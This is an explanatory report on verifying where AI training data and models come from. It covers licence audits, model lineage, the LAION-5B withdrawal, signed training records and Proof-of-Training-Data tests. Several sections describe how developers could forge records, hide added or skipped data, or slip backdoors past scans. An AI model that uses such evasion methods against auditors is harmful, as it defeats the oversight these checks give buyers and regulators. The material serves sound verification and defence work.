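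The annotators checked what each creator had declared, but did not establish that the creator owned the text. Someone who scrapes news articles can attach a permissive licence to writing that belongs to the newspapers. When the initiative later extended its audits to speech and video, it found that most of the datasets had no restrictive licence of their own, but most of the material in them came from sources that restricted commercial use. In another audit, from 2024, it estimated that 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web text, came from sites whose terms of service by then restricted crawling. Some of those sites had changed their terms after the crawl, so a useful record needs the date of collection and the terms that applied then.

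About 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that the dataset creators never identified, so an audit done years later could not recover those datasets' histories.

### Family trees of models

Records of models have similar gaps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models on Hugging Face at the time, the largest public repository of models. It builds family trees from tags on the models' pages, which can identify a model's parent and how the two are related. The child may be a fine-tuned or compressed version of the parent, a merger of several models, or an adapter, a small set of extra weights used together with the parent's.

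The tree for Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, has 147 members over five generations. Granite has 18 children, of which 13 are compressed versions and five are fine-tuned. Only two, both fine-tuned, have descendants. Someone looking for the models affected by a fault in Granite could start with this tree, if its links are correct.

Those links come from declared metadata. If the person who uploads a model leaves out its parent, the model appears to start a new family, and all its descendants are placed in that family too. Laufer and colleagues also measured what they call genetic similarity, but they compared the wording of tags and model cards, which can't reveal an undeclared parent. Other researchers have developed tests that look for undeclared parents by examining the models themselves.

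Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models in which both generations were on record, and the licence differed in about 48,000 of them (15%). Most changes were from restrictive or commercial terms to more open ones. For instance, Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences that contain no such conditions.

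A fine-tuner may be entitled to license her own additions separately, so a new licence label doesn't always break the old terms. But labelling the result "MIT" doesn't normally cancel Google's conditions. A certifier would have to read the licence of every ancestor, because one who read only the last label could approve a use that the first licence prohibits.

Derived models also had less documentation than their parents. The parent's model card was about twice as long on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A short card can be reasonable when someone only compresses a model, because they have little to add and can refer readers to the parent's card. Software that writes the card during training may also record the base model more reliably than a person would, but it can't determine where the data came from. The most common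 dataset entry in the site's metadata is "imagefolder", which is a generic name for a local folder of images and doesn't identify the training data.

Derived models are a large part of what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, attributes 21% of downloads to models made by supervised fine-tuning and another 16% to models made by continuing a base model's pretraining. Four trained annotators examined models by hand for the study because the site's metadata and model cards didn't contain all the information it needed.

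### What withdrawing a dataset would require

Incomplete records matter most when someone has to act on them quickly. LAION-5B was a public list of more than five billion links to web images, with captions. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, withdrew it in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found that some links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. By then, developers had been using it for more than a year to train image generators, including the early versions of Stable Diffusion.

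To decide which certificates to revoke for models trained on LAION-5B data, a certifier would first need to identify every dataset made from LAION-5B. Stable Diffusion's developers, for example, trained it partly on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of the more attractive images. A search of training records for "LAION-5B" would miss a model that listed only LAION-Aesthetics. To connect that model to LAION-5B, the certifier would need the LAION-Aesthetics record to name LAION-5B as its source.

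She would next have to find out what each developer had downloaded, which a line in a model card reading "trained on LAION-5B" would not show. LAION distributed links, and web pages disappear or change, so two developers who used the same list a year apart ended up with somewhat different pictures. One of them may never have received the illegal images. Hashes of the downloaded files would show whether a developer had received them, provided the developer had kept the hashes and an authorised body could compare them with those of known illegal images.

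Each affected model may also have descendants, including fine-tuned versions, versions of those versions, mergers, and models trained on pictures that any of them generated. Small gaps in the records add up with each step. If one uploader in ten fails to name the parent, and the omissions are independent, the certifier can trace only about 66% of the models four steps from the original (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The Granite tree is four steps deep. Uploaders with something to hide may also be the most likely to leave out the parent, in which case an estimate based on the average omission rate would be too optimistic.

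Whether a certifier should revoke every certificate she can trace to the dataset depends on what the certificates claim. A certificate that a model learned only from lawful material is false if the illegal images were in its training data. A certificate about the model's behaviour may still be true, because a model trained on five billion images may have retained nothing recognisable from the few illegal ones. The sensible response in that case would be to suspend the certificate and test the model again. Neither revoking nor suspending a certificate would recall copies of the model that people had already downloaded. LAION published a cleaned version of its list in August 2024, but that does not change models already trained on the old list.

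### Building the record in advance

Some open-source developers have concluded that records should exist before anyone needs them, and Apache Sourcelume is one attempt to provide them. *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (Apache Software Foundation, 2026) presents it as a layer on top of dataset description formats that lets people sign and publish existing descriptions.

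Nierbeck and Goodyear (2026), in *Tiny model, full provenance*, cite the high rate of missing licences as a reason for the project. Sourcelume has two kinds of record. A dataset record covers the dataset's origin, who has held it, and its licensing. A model record refers to dataset records by permanent identifiers and gives the number of tokens taken from each dataset and its share of the total. The developer marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. Software can read both kinds of record, and a public registry can store them. If a registry held enough records, a certifier who learned of a bad dataset could look up its identifier and get a list of the models that declared it. A certifier in the LAION case would have wanted that list first.

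As of November 2026, the project's developers had tried the dataset format on only one public collection, the Mímir corpus from Danish Foundation Models, and were demonstrating the model format with a deliberately small sample model. They checked the Mímir records against the tables in the corpus's own report. This check shows that the format can hold the information and that the developers copied it correctly, but any mistake in the report would also be in the records.

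Nierbeck and Goodyear acknowledge this limit. They call Sourcelume "plumbing" and say that it neither certifies anything nor decides whether a licensing claim is true. They hope that people will check claims once these are published in a common form. This hope has some merit, since a registry would make it easy to spot when two developers give different licences for the same dataset. However, it would not reveal a dataset that a developer left out of a record marked "complete".

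Their assumption that model producers "know exactly what they trained on" is less convincing. The Zephyr team could not say exactly what its base model was trained on, and anyone who trains on the Flan Collection inherits 450 licences that someone else may or may not have looked up.

The size of training data is another difficulty. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project, prepares its data, starting with 152 open datasets that contain 18.7 billion documents and about 25 trillion tokens. Tracing each document by hand is not feasible at this scale, but keeping records for whole datasets is, since Marin publishes its list of sources and its processing code.

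Marin's processing also complicates the record. Its software removes 2.33 billion duplicate documents across all the datasets, sorts the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality, and then sets how much to draw from each group. To state each dataset's share, as a Sourcelume record does, a developer working this way has to keep every document's source attached throughout. If a page appeared in two datasets and the software kept the copy from one, withdrawing the other dataset would leave the page in place, and the record would show this only if it listed both sources.

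OpenWALDO, launched in August 2026, would avoid some of this work by having many developers train on one shared collection. GlobeNewswire's *Rocky Linux founder Gregory Kurtzer builds OpenWALDO* (2026), the project's own press release, promises an AI bill of materials that connects sources and licences to training runs and released models. Everyone who used the collection would benefit from corrections to the shared record, but they would also be affected by any unnoticed error in it.

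### Closed models

All of these audits relied on material that anyone could download. The leading commercial developers publish neither their weights nor their datasets, so nobody can calculate a comparable error rate for their records. It could be lower than the rates found for Hugging Face, because a large company can pay lawyers to review licences and require its engineers to log every run, or higher, because outsiders can't point out mistakes.

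Closed models leave some traces in open records. Mahari and colleagues marked which collections contained text generated by OpenAI's models. They cite WizardCoder, a programming model that its developers trained on such text but licensed for commercial use. The family trees would not show that connection, because they link a model to a parent only if it was built on the parent's weights. To find the open descendants of a closed model, a certifier would therefore have to search dataset records as well as model records.

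A closed developer could allow a smaller version of the 2023 audit without publishing anything. An outside team bound by confidentiality could draw 100 datasets at random from the company's internal list and trace each one by hand. If 30 of the records were wrong, the error rate for the whole list would probably be between about 21% and 39%.

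## Signed records of training runs

Many of the errors that auditors found on Hugging Face arose because people described datasets and models by hand, sometimes long after making them. A training platform can instead write the record as it trains the model, then sign it so that anyone can detect later changes. Software companies already record how they build ordinary programs in the same way.

### How AIBoMGen makes a record

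AIBoMGen is an open-source prototype from Ghent University and the research centre imec. Its designers, Vandendriessche and colleagues, want a neutral party to run the training so that buyers don't have to rely on the developer's account of it. The developer submits a job through a restricted web interface by uploading a dataset and a starting model and choosing settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data). She can't log in to the training machine or run her own program on it.

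The platform then works through a fixed sequence:

1. A scheduler sends the job to a worker, a program that downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated software environment called a container.
2. The worker notes the settings, the software in the container and the computing resources used.
3. When training ends, it computes a hash of every input and output, including the dataset, the starting model, the trained model, the test results and the logs.
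4. It lists the hashes in a file and signs it with the platform's secret key. The file follows in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Each in-toto file covers one step and lists the "materials" that went in and the "products" that came out.
5. It writes and signs a bill of materials that refers to the in-toto file, then uploads everything to storage where only the platform can change files.

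The bill of materials uses CycloneDX, a common format for software inventories. It describes the model, datasets, settings and software environment, and summarises a scan for known security flaws in the container.

A buyer can upload the bill to the platform, which checks its format, its signature and the in-toto file behind it. She can also submit the in-toto file alone, or together with the model she received to see whether the hashes match. The platform can also check every file still in its storage against the recorded hash. A careful buyer would take the platform's public key and repeat the signature and hash checks on her own computer, because a dishonest operator could report that every check passed.

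This design can establish that the list of inputs to a run is complete, because only the uploaded files and the platform's own software can enter the run, and the worker hashes all the uploads. A developer's own list of sources can't establish this, so Fairly Trained has to take completeness on trust.

This approach limits developers' freedom to experiment. Vandendriessche and colleagues argue that developers who could run their own code could bypass the record or falsify it. The prototype therefore accepts only a few approved kinds of job, in which a model learns to classify or predict from tables or images. The Olmo team, which trained a language model with its own code on up to 1,024 processors, could not have used the prototype.

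The order of the steps also leaves a small gap. As the paper describes it, the worker hashes the inputs only after training, so if something altered the dataset during the run, the record would contain the altered file's hash. Hashing the inputs before training as well would easily fix this.

### Speed and security

On a single computer with a consumer graphics card, training took 13 seconds for 5 epochs and 231 seconds for 100. Making the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That is about 3% of the total time for the shortest job and less than 0.2% for the longest.

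These were tiny jobs, and larger files take longer to hash. For a large model, hashing would probably still take little time compared with training. Olmo 3's training mix of 6 trillion tokens would occupy about 24 terabytes at four bytes per token. One machine hashing a gigabyte per second would finish in less than seven hours, while the main training run of the larger Olmo 3 model took more than six weeks.

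There is less evidence on security. Vandendriessche and colleagues state that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all the files it records, which follows almost directly from how hashes work. They also discuss possible attacks on the platform itself and defences against them, but report no detection rates for these attacks. One threat is a model file with hidden code that runs when the worker opens it. The platform uses a safe loading mode to block such code, but an attacker who got around it and escaped the container could compromise the worker. Because the worker also signs the records, the attacker might then be able to forge them.

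### A swapped dataset

Suppose a company fine-tunes a base model to answer pharmacists' questions, using one dataset of drug leaflets and another of questions with answers. It then compresses the fine-tuned model. The table gives the first four characters of each (invented) hash.

| Step | Who signs the record | What went in | What came out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release of the base model | The base model's developer | Not stated | Base model 7c1e |
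| Fine-tuning | The platform | Base model 7c1e; leaflets a2f9; questions 51d0; settings | Fine-tuned model e83b |
| Compression | The platform | Fine-tuned model e83b; method and settings | Compressed model 0d46 |

AIBoMGen can't yet produce this chain because each of its bills covers one training job. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave the linking of bills for future work. In-toto supports chains by letting a project's owner sign a plan that specifies which steps must happen, who may sign each one, and which products of one step must reappear as materials of the next.

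A buyer of the compressed model would check the records in reverse order. Her file's hash, 0d46, matches the output of the compression step. The input to that step, e83b, matches the output of fine-tuning, and the base model's hash, 7c1e, matches the one its own developer signed. The signatures are also valid. To check the two datasets, she or an auditor would need the files themselves.

Suppose an employee discovers that the question set contains questions from a national pharmacy exam on which the company has advertised a high score. Before the auditor arrives, he replaces the archived file with a cleaned copy. The auditor hashes the copy and gets c97a, but the fine-tuning record lists 51d0. Every other check still passes, so she knows which file doesn't match, but not how or why it changed.

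The employee has several ways to try to hide the swap:

- He could change 51d0 to c97a in the record, but the platform's signature would no longer match.
- He could sign the edited record himself, but the auditor would see that the key wasn't the platform's.
- He could have the platform repeat the fine-tuning with the cleaned data. This would produce an honest record, but almost certainly of a model with a different hash from the one already on sale.
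- He could persuade the platform's operator to sign a false record. Every check would then pass.

When a dataset is a list of links to pictures, such as LAION-5B, a hash of the list would not identify the pictures a developer had downloaded.

### True records that mislead

The platform's signature, like any signature, can't show that a statement is true or that the data are sound. If a developer uploads pirated books in a file named "licensed-books", the platform will record that name. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a bill of materials could help with consent and licensing because it can record them in "explicit, verifiable fields". A buyer can verify that nobody has changed a field since the platform signed it, but she would have to see the contract to know whether the licence exists. If an attacker poisons a dataset before the upload, the poisoned file still gets a valid hash.

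A developer could mislead buyers with a record in which every entry is correct. She could train a model elsewhere on any data she liked, upload it as her "starting model", and have the platform train it for one short pass on licensed data. The record would contain the starting model's correct hash but no information about how she trained it. A certifier should therefore treat a starting model without its own record as an undisclosed dataset of unknown size. The pharmacists' model has this problem, because its base model's developer signed the file but disclosed nothing about the training data.

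A developer who trains on her own machines can sign a similar record, but outsiders would need another way to check that the declared data produced the weights, such as recomputing part of the training.

### Trusting the operator

AIBoMGen lets a buyer rely less on the developer's account of a training run, but she has to trust the platform's operator, who controls the worker, the storage and the only signing key. SLSA's *Build Track* recognises this problem by defining an administrator as a privileged user who may be able to tamper with builds. Even the top level in SLSA's *Security levels* addresses tampering during a build mainly by protecting the platform from its users, so the platform's owner could still falsify records.

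Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. That might work for small models, but for a leading commercial model the agency would need many thousands of processors, and the developer would have to hand over its data and weights. xAI would be unlikely to agree, since it went to court to avoid publishing even a summary of its datasets. A large cloud company could run the platform instead because it has the processors, but it earns money from the developers whose records it would be signing.

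One safeguard is a transparency log, a public list that accepts new entries and reveals whether someone has altered or deleted an old one. Software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash represents the whole list. The log's operator signs and publishes that final hash, which would change if anyone altered an old entry. Proving that a log of a billion entries contains a particular record takes about 30 hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes. Outsiders have to compare the published hashes over time and with one another, since the operator could otherwise show different lists to different people.

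If the platform in the pharmacy example had to log every record, its operator could still sign a false one for the dishonest employee. But the log would then contain two records for model e83b with different datasets, and an auditor who searched for the model would find both. The log would not help if the first record the operator signed was false. It would limit the damage from a stolen key, because a thief could not insert forged records among the older entries.

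Sigstore combines a log of this kind with a simpler way to sign. Signers normally have to guard a secret key for years. With Sigstore, they log in with an existing account and receive a certificate for a key that they use once and discard. The certificate is valid for only a few minutes. The log records the signature, and a buyer checks that the right account made it while the certificate was valid. Vandendriessche and colleagues list Sigstore and its log, Rekor, as possible additions to AIBoMGen.

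Hardware attestation shifts some of the trust from the operator to the chip's manufacturer. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The processor hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If an auditor has examined the training program and knows its hash, she can check that this exact program ran. If the program also hashes the data and the weights, the operator can't easily substitute other values.

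Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three systems that use such hardware. Atlas runs on protected areas in Intel processors and logs the steps of training and use. Laminator produces signed cards about a model's training, behaviour and statistical properties. AICert uses a separate security chip to record which software the machine started with, and ties the settings and dataset hashes to the resulting weights, but it works only for fine-tuning in one predefined container. The special hardware adds cost, and past attacks have extracted secrets from Intel's protected areas through indirect signs such as timing.

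AIBoMGen doesn't use protected hardware, but Vandendriessche and colleagues see such hardware as a way to let developers run more of their own code in future. An auditor would then have to read and understand each developer's program, because they could learn little about what it did from its hash alone.

### Checking models on arrival

A signed record is useful only if someone checks it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate that models and other components would have to pass before a company trains, fine-tunes or deploys with them. Each would arrive with signed claims tied to its hash. Six of these concern training:

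| Training claim | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Data | Names and versions or hashes of the datasets; how the developer sampled them |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and exact code version |
| Software | Container and library versions |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds and similar choices |
| Hardware | Type of processor; versions of drivers and tools |
| Run | Start and end times; hashes of the logs and outputs |

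An examiner could use the end time to check that training finished before she wrote her questions, if she trusts whoever set the clock. The list has no entry for a base or teacher model, even though the paper considers companies that fine-tune a pretrained model.

Another six claims about the release cover the model's identity, file format, any code packaged with it, security scans, basic tests and the permissions it needs to run. The gate would verify the signatures and attestations, scan the files, and then allow, quarantine or block the model.

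The gate would normally quarantine a model with missing claims. Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads an unsigned model from a public site, in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate holds the model back and lists what is missing, so the team can look for a signed version or convert the file to a safer format. If a test in a sealed environment shows something suspicious, such as an unexpected attempt to connect to the internet, the gate blocks the model. Tan and colleagues don't specify what should happen if a signature is invalid rather than missing, though blocking the model would be the obvious response.

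Quarantine is a sensible default while so few models have signed training records. A gate that blocked every model without one would leave staff with little to use, and they would soon look for ways around it. But if managers routinely approve exceptions, the gate will protect very little. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often managers approve them.

They haven't tested the gate yet. They plan to count an attack step as covered if it triggers at least one of the gate's rules, so a gate that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The rate of false alarms on harmless models, which they also plan to measure, will matter just as much. They acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably find a subtle backdoor in the weights.

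### What governments recommend

Buyers also need to know what to ask for, and in May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for an AI bill of materials. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it with its counterparts in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, in collaboration with the European Commission. The list's seven parts cover the bill itself, the whole system, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security and performance.

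It calls for most of what a certifier of lineage would want, including the author's signature and the hash of each model and dataset. For datasets, it also covers origin, processing, licence and how the developer made any synthetic data. Its description of lineage includes the models used for fine-tuning or distillation, which would cover a teacher model.

But the list is voluntary, and some entries are loosely specified. Lineage is part of a general description of the model, alongside its abilities and limitations, and the entry on training can be a link to a model card. Software can't easily trace a chain of models through such prose. The suggested statistics for datasets, such as mean and variance, suit a table of measurements better than a collection of web pages.

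CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with a larger group of agencies, covers software in general. It distinguishes a bill's source and integrity, which a signature can confirm, from its accuracy and completeness, which need other checks. For example, analysis tools may find components that the author left out. No comparable tool can list every dataset that influenced a model's weights.

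CISA also wants authors to state whether a missing item is unknown to them or withheld. This distinction would be very useful in lineage records because a certifier would know which company to ask. For example, the Zephyr team could mark its base model's training data "unknown", and Mistral could mark the same data "withheld".

Since the G7 list is voluntary, a buyer who wants these records may have to require them in the contract. The law firm Foley imagines a factory whose inspection software starts missing defects after an update. If the factory had a record for each version, it could see whether the supplier had changed the data, the model or a software component. Foley recommends requiring a new record whenever the supplier retrains the model or makes a material change to its datasets. The supplier should also promise that the records are accurate and complete, and allow an audit if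 an inaccurate one contributes to a failure. If the supplier won't disclose some details, it could let an independent reviewer see them. Foley warns that a supplier's own attestation may not be enough in high-stakes litigation.

If the factory uses the model over the internet, it never receives the weights, so it can't compute their hash. The supplier could show the factory a flawless record of one model while running another. Hardware attestation could in principle prove which weights the supplier's server had loaded, but without attestation the factory has to trust the supplier.

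## Proof-of-Training-Data: checking a developer's account of training

AIBoMGen can attest to a training run because a neutral platform carries it out. Large developers train on their own machines, so an outsider usually has to test their account afterwards. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) first formally defined this problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and called it Proof-of-Training-Data. They also proposed tests that can expose a developer who lies about a large part of the data but will probably miss one who leaves out a small dataset.

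### What the verifier has to decide

A developer, the prover, trains a model and then tells a verifier which dataset it used. A protocol is valid if the verifier accepts a true account with high probability and rejects a false one with high probability, whatever computationally feasible method was used to fake it. Neither probability can be exactly 1, because repeated runs on the same hardware differ slightly and the verifier checks only samples.

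Proof-of-Training-Data grew out of Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to settle disputes about who owns a model. The owner shows a record of the training, and the scheme is considered secure against a thief if faking such a record takes at least as much computation as training the model. That standard is too low for checking data, because a developer who wants to hide pirated books might be willing to use more computation to fake a record than it used for training.

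*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery would let a developer produce two valid records for one model, with different data in each. The model would then appear both to have learned and not to have learned from the examples that differ, so neither record would be evidence about those examples.

In the protocol of Choi and colleagues, the developer gives the verifier a training transcript containing the data in order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which divide the run into segments. The verifier must establish that training on the stated data leads from each checkpoint to the next, and that the developer could not have found another dataset that leads to the same final weights. Without the second condition, a developer could declare the finished weights as its starting point and claim to have trained on almost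 nothing.

A government that repeated the whole training run for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The protocol therefore has the verifier repeat only a few segments and check the rest with tests that need less computation.

### Repeating a segment

To check segment *i*, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, *W*ᵢ₋₁, and trains on the data that the transcript gives for it. She ends up with weights *Ŵ*ᵢ and compares them with the reported checkpoint *W*ᵢ:

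error = ‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The numerator is the distance between the weights the two runs end with, and the denominator is the average distance the runs moved the weights during the segment. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 1 unit apart, the error is 0.1.

The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen tolerance. If she sets the tolerance too low, honest developers will fail because of hardware noise, and if she sets it too high, small changes to the data will pass. Choi and colleagues treat this test as decisive for a suspicious segment, but it takes too much compute to run on every segment.

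### Looking for recently learned text

The cheaper tests rely on a habit of language models. For a while after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this with a simple score for a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. The score for a text *d* is the average loss on held-out text, which the developer set aside and didn't train on, minus the loss on *d*. If those losses are 3.2 and 3.0, the score is 0.2. In an honest run, the average score for a training segment's data peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment and then fades. If the developer invented that checkpoint, the peak is missing.

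A related test estimates how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier measures how much each text's score rose during the segment and finds the range containing the tenth of held-out texts whose scores rose least. If the model trained on the whole segment, very few of the segment's texts should fall in that range. If the developer skipped half of the texts, that half should behave like held-out text, so a tenth of it, or 5% of the segment, should fall in the range. Dividing 5% by 10% gives 50%, the fraction skipped. Some texts the model trained on may also fall in the range, so the result is an upper limit on the fraction skipped.

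An author who suspects that a model learned from her book can't use memorisation so easily. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that she would need to know how often her test gives a positive result for a model that never saw the book, and she has no such model. A verifier with a transcript is better off because she has a checkpoint from before the model saw the text and held-out texts from the same dataset. But the verifier can test only the texts that the developer declared.

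### Tying the starting weights to the data

Training normally begins from random weights and takes the data in a random order. A computer generates both from a number called a seed. Choi and colleagues require the developer to compute the seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *s*_rand)

*H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the items in the dataset, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The developer chooses *s*_rand, a 32-bit number, to allow several experiments on the same data. Public algorithms turn the seed into the starting weights and the data order, and the last items in that order become the held-out text, so the developer can't choose that text either.

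Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the whole order of the training data. If a developer substituted a cleaner dataset after training, the new order would therefore not match the traces in the checkpoints. The seed also blocks a known trick from the Proof-of-Learning literature, in which a dishonest developer designs training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. Designing such examples requires knowing the current weights, but the developer has to fix all the data before those weights can be known.

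This rule would catch a developer who trains a model elsewhere and presents it to a platform as a harmless "starting model". It also makes the protocol awkward for most fine-tuning, which starts from someone else's weights. The Zephyr team, for example, started from Mistral's weights and could not have derived them from a seed, so a verifier would also have needed Mistral's transcript.

The argument that no second dataset could lead to the same weights is informal. Choi and colleagues give reasons to think that large networks with different random starting points end up with weights that are far apart. They acknowledge that the argument fails for some models, such as linear ones, which reach nearly the same solution from any starting point.

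### The GPT-2 experiment

Choi and colleagues tried their tests on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. They then simulated four kinds of false account:

| False account | What gave it away | What the developer might still try |
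| --- | --- | --- |
| Gluing: join the early checkpoints of one run to the late checkpoints of another, to hide what the other run learned before the join | An unusually large change in the weights at the join; no trace of the data declared for earlier segments | Invent checkpoints to bridge the gap |
| Interpolation: invent those checkpoints by blending the two ends | No trace of the data supposedly used, even in a 1% sample | Train each invented checkpoint briefly on the right data, at the risk of another unusual change in the weights |
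| Addition: train on undeclared data as well | A larger change in the weights than in nearby segments; a different result when the verifier repeats the segment | Add only a little, or add some to every segment so that none stands out |
| Subtraction: skip some of the declared data | The test for skipped data, using a 1% sample | Skip very little |

Added data matters most to a certifier, but the memorisation test can't detect it because the verifier doesn't know which texts to look for. In the experiment, the added data was either 50% more web text or 5% code from GitHub, placed in a single training segment. The 5% is about 25 million tokens, or about 200 books of 120,000 tokens each. Repeating the segment revealed even the 5% addition, but the verifier first has to pick the right segment.

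A developer could hide the unusual change in the weights by skipping as much declared data as it secretly added. The test for skipped data is meant to catch this combination.

Choi and colleagues also examined published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models whose training data order is public. The memorisation effect was clearer in the billion-weight model than in the 70-million-weight model, where it had almost vanished by the end of training. This is encouraging for larger models, although a billion weights is few by current standards.

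The new tests take 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The verifier runs the model on samples of 1% of the data, four times in all, and running a model on a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3. This figure excludes retraining. In a run with 18 segments, each segment the verifier retrains adds 5.6%, so a check that includes two of them takes about 12% as much computation as the original run.

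### How many segments to repeat

Suppose the tests that need little compute find nothing suspicious, so the verifier picks two of the 18 segments at random to repeat. Suppose also that repeating an altered segment always exposes it. If the developer altered one segment, the verifier has a 2 in 18 chance of picking it, or 11%. If the developer altered nine, the chance that both picks are unaltered is 9/18 × 8/17, or 24%, so the verifier catches the lie 76% of the time.

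| Altered segments | Caught if she repeats 2 | Caught if she repeats 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 3 | 31% | 73% |
| 9 | 76% | 99.5% |

Repeating six segments costs a third of the original training. Even then, a developer who altered only one would escape two times in three.

More frequent checkpoints would help without requiring more retraining. If the developer saved ten times as many, the run would have 180 short segments, and the verifier could repeat 20 of them with the same compute as two long ones. An alteration that filled one long segment would now fill ten short ones, and her chance of picking at least one would rise from 11% to about 70%. The developer would need more storage, but this seems reasonable to ask. The improvement disappears if the whole alteration fits inside one short segment.

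Whether 11% is enough depends on what happens to a developer who gets caught. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it is very likely to get away with it. A company that could lose a valuable certificate might not risk a one in nine chance of being caught, but one that has already trained on illegal material may have little to lose. The verifier must pick the segments after the developer has handed over the transcript, or the developer could report only those segments honestly.

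### What the tests miss

Choi and colleagues call their methods a first proposal and list several ways around them. The most serious for certification is adding a small amount of undisclosed data. They say the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors, either of which may involve very little data. A certifier of licensed training data, such as Fairly Trained, could use the tests to catch a developer that trained largely on scraped text, but probably not one that added a few hundred pirated novels.

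The tests also can't detect small direct edits to the weights. A developer might disguise a large change by training more slowly than it reports, and might evade detection by combining attacks that the tests detect only individually.

The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training material during training and nobody can hash that material in advance. The Olmo team's last round of fine-tuning used reinforcement learning. A verifier could check Olmo's pretraining and still know nothing about this final stage, which strongly affects how the model answers questions.

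Confidentiality is a practical obstacle because the developer has to give the verifier its data, code and weights. Shavit had earlier suggested running the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he proposed this because cryptographic proofs were too inefficient at that scale. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also puts isolated clusters first, with cryptographic proofs as an option if they mature.

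The verifier also needs hardware that can reproduce part of the original run, and few certifiers own a cluster like Olmo's. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask the developer to repeat a segment and save more checkpoints along the way. She then picks one of the shorter segments between them and asks again, until a segment is small enough to repeat on her own machines.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed several of these limits as problems for future research. It added the question of how to verify that a developer did not use a given dataset.

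### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the checking into the training run. Its software writes a signed record of every training step, with hashes of the data used and short fingerprints of the model's state before and after. The state at the end of one step must match the state at the start of the next, so the developer cannot train on other data between steps. The software also repeats a random sample of steps to check that the recorded data produce the recorded change.

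The short steps make sampling much more effective. If the software repeats 1% of steps at random, it has a 95% chance of repeating at least one of 300 altered steps, but only about a 10% chance if ten steps were altered. In the GPT-2 run, 300 altered steps could fit inside a single segment, and a verifier who repeated two of the 18 segments would have had an 11% chance of finding them.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. When they spread undeclared data evenly through a run, the method was nearly certain to detect any amount large enough for a meaningful poisoning attack. The memorisation tests from 2023 were unreliable at detecting added data, as Choi and colleagues had predicted.

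The verifier can check the finished record on one ordinary processor core, without the training cluster. If she has the training data, she can also check whether it included a given text. That is close to what a buyer wants from a certificate of exclusion, although a hash can't be used to detect a paraphrase or translation of the text.

However, the program that signs the records runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma have disguised its code to make it hard for a developer to copy or alter, and they state that they assume nobody will succeed. That assumption is more plausible for a student competing for a place on their public leaderboard than for a large company with a lot of money at stake. Their formal proof avoids the assumption by replacing the disguised program with a cryptographic proof, which would be slower.

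### Proving training without showing the data

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for training. The developer publishes a commitment to its dataset, which, like a hash, fixes the data without disclosing them. The developer then proves that it correctly trained the model on that dataset. In most such schemes the proof covers every step, so one altered segment among 18 would make it fail, and the verifier would not depend on luck to catch the change.

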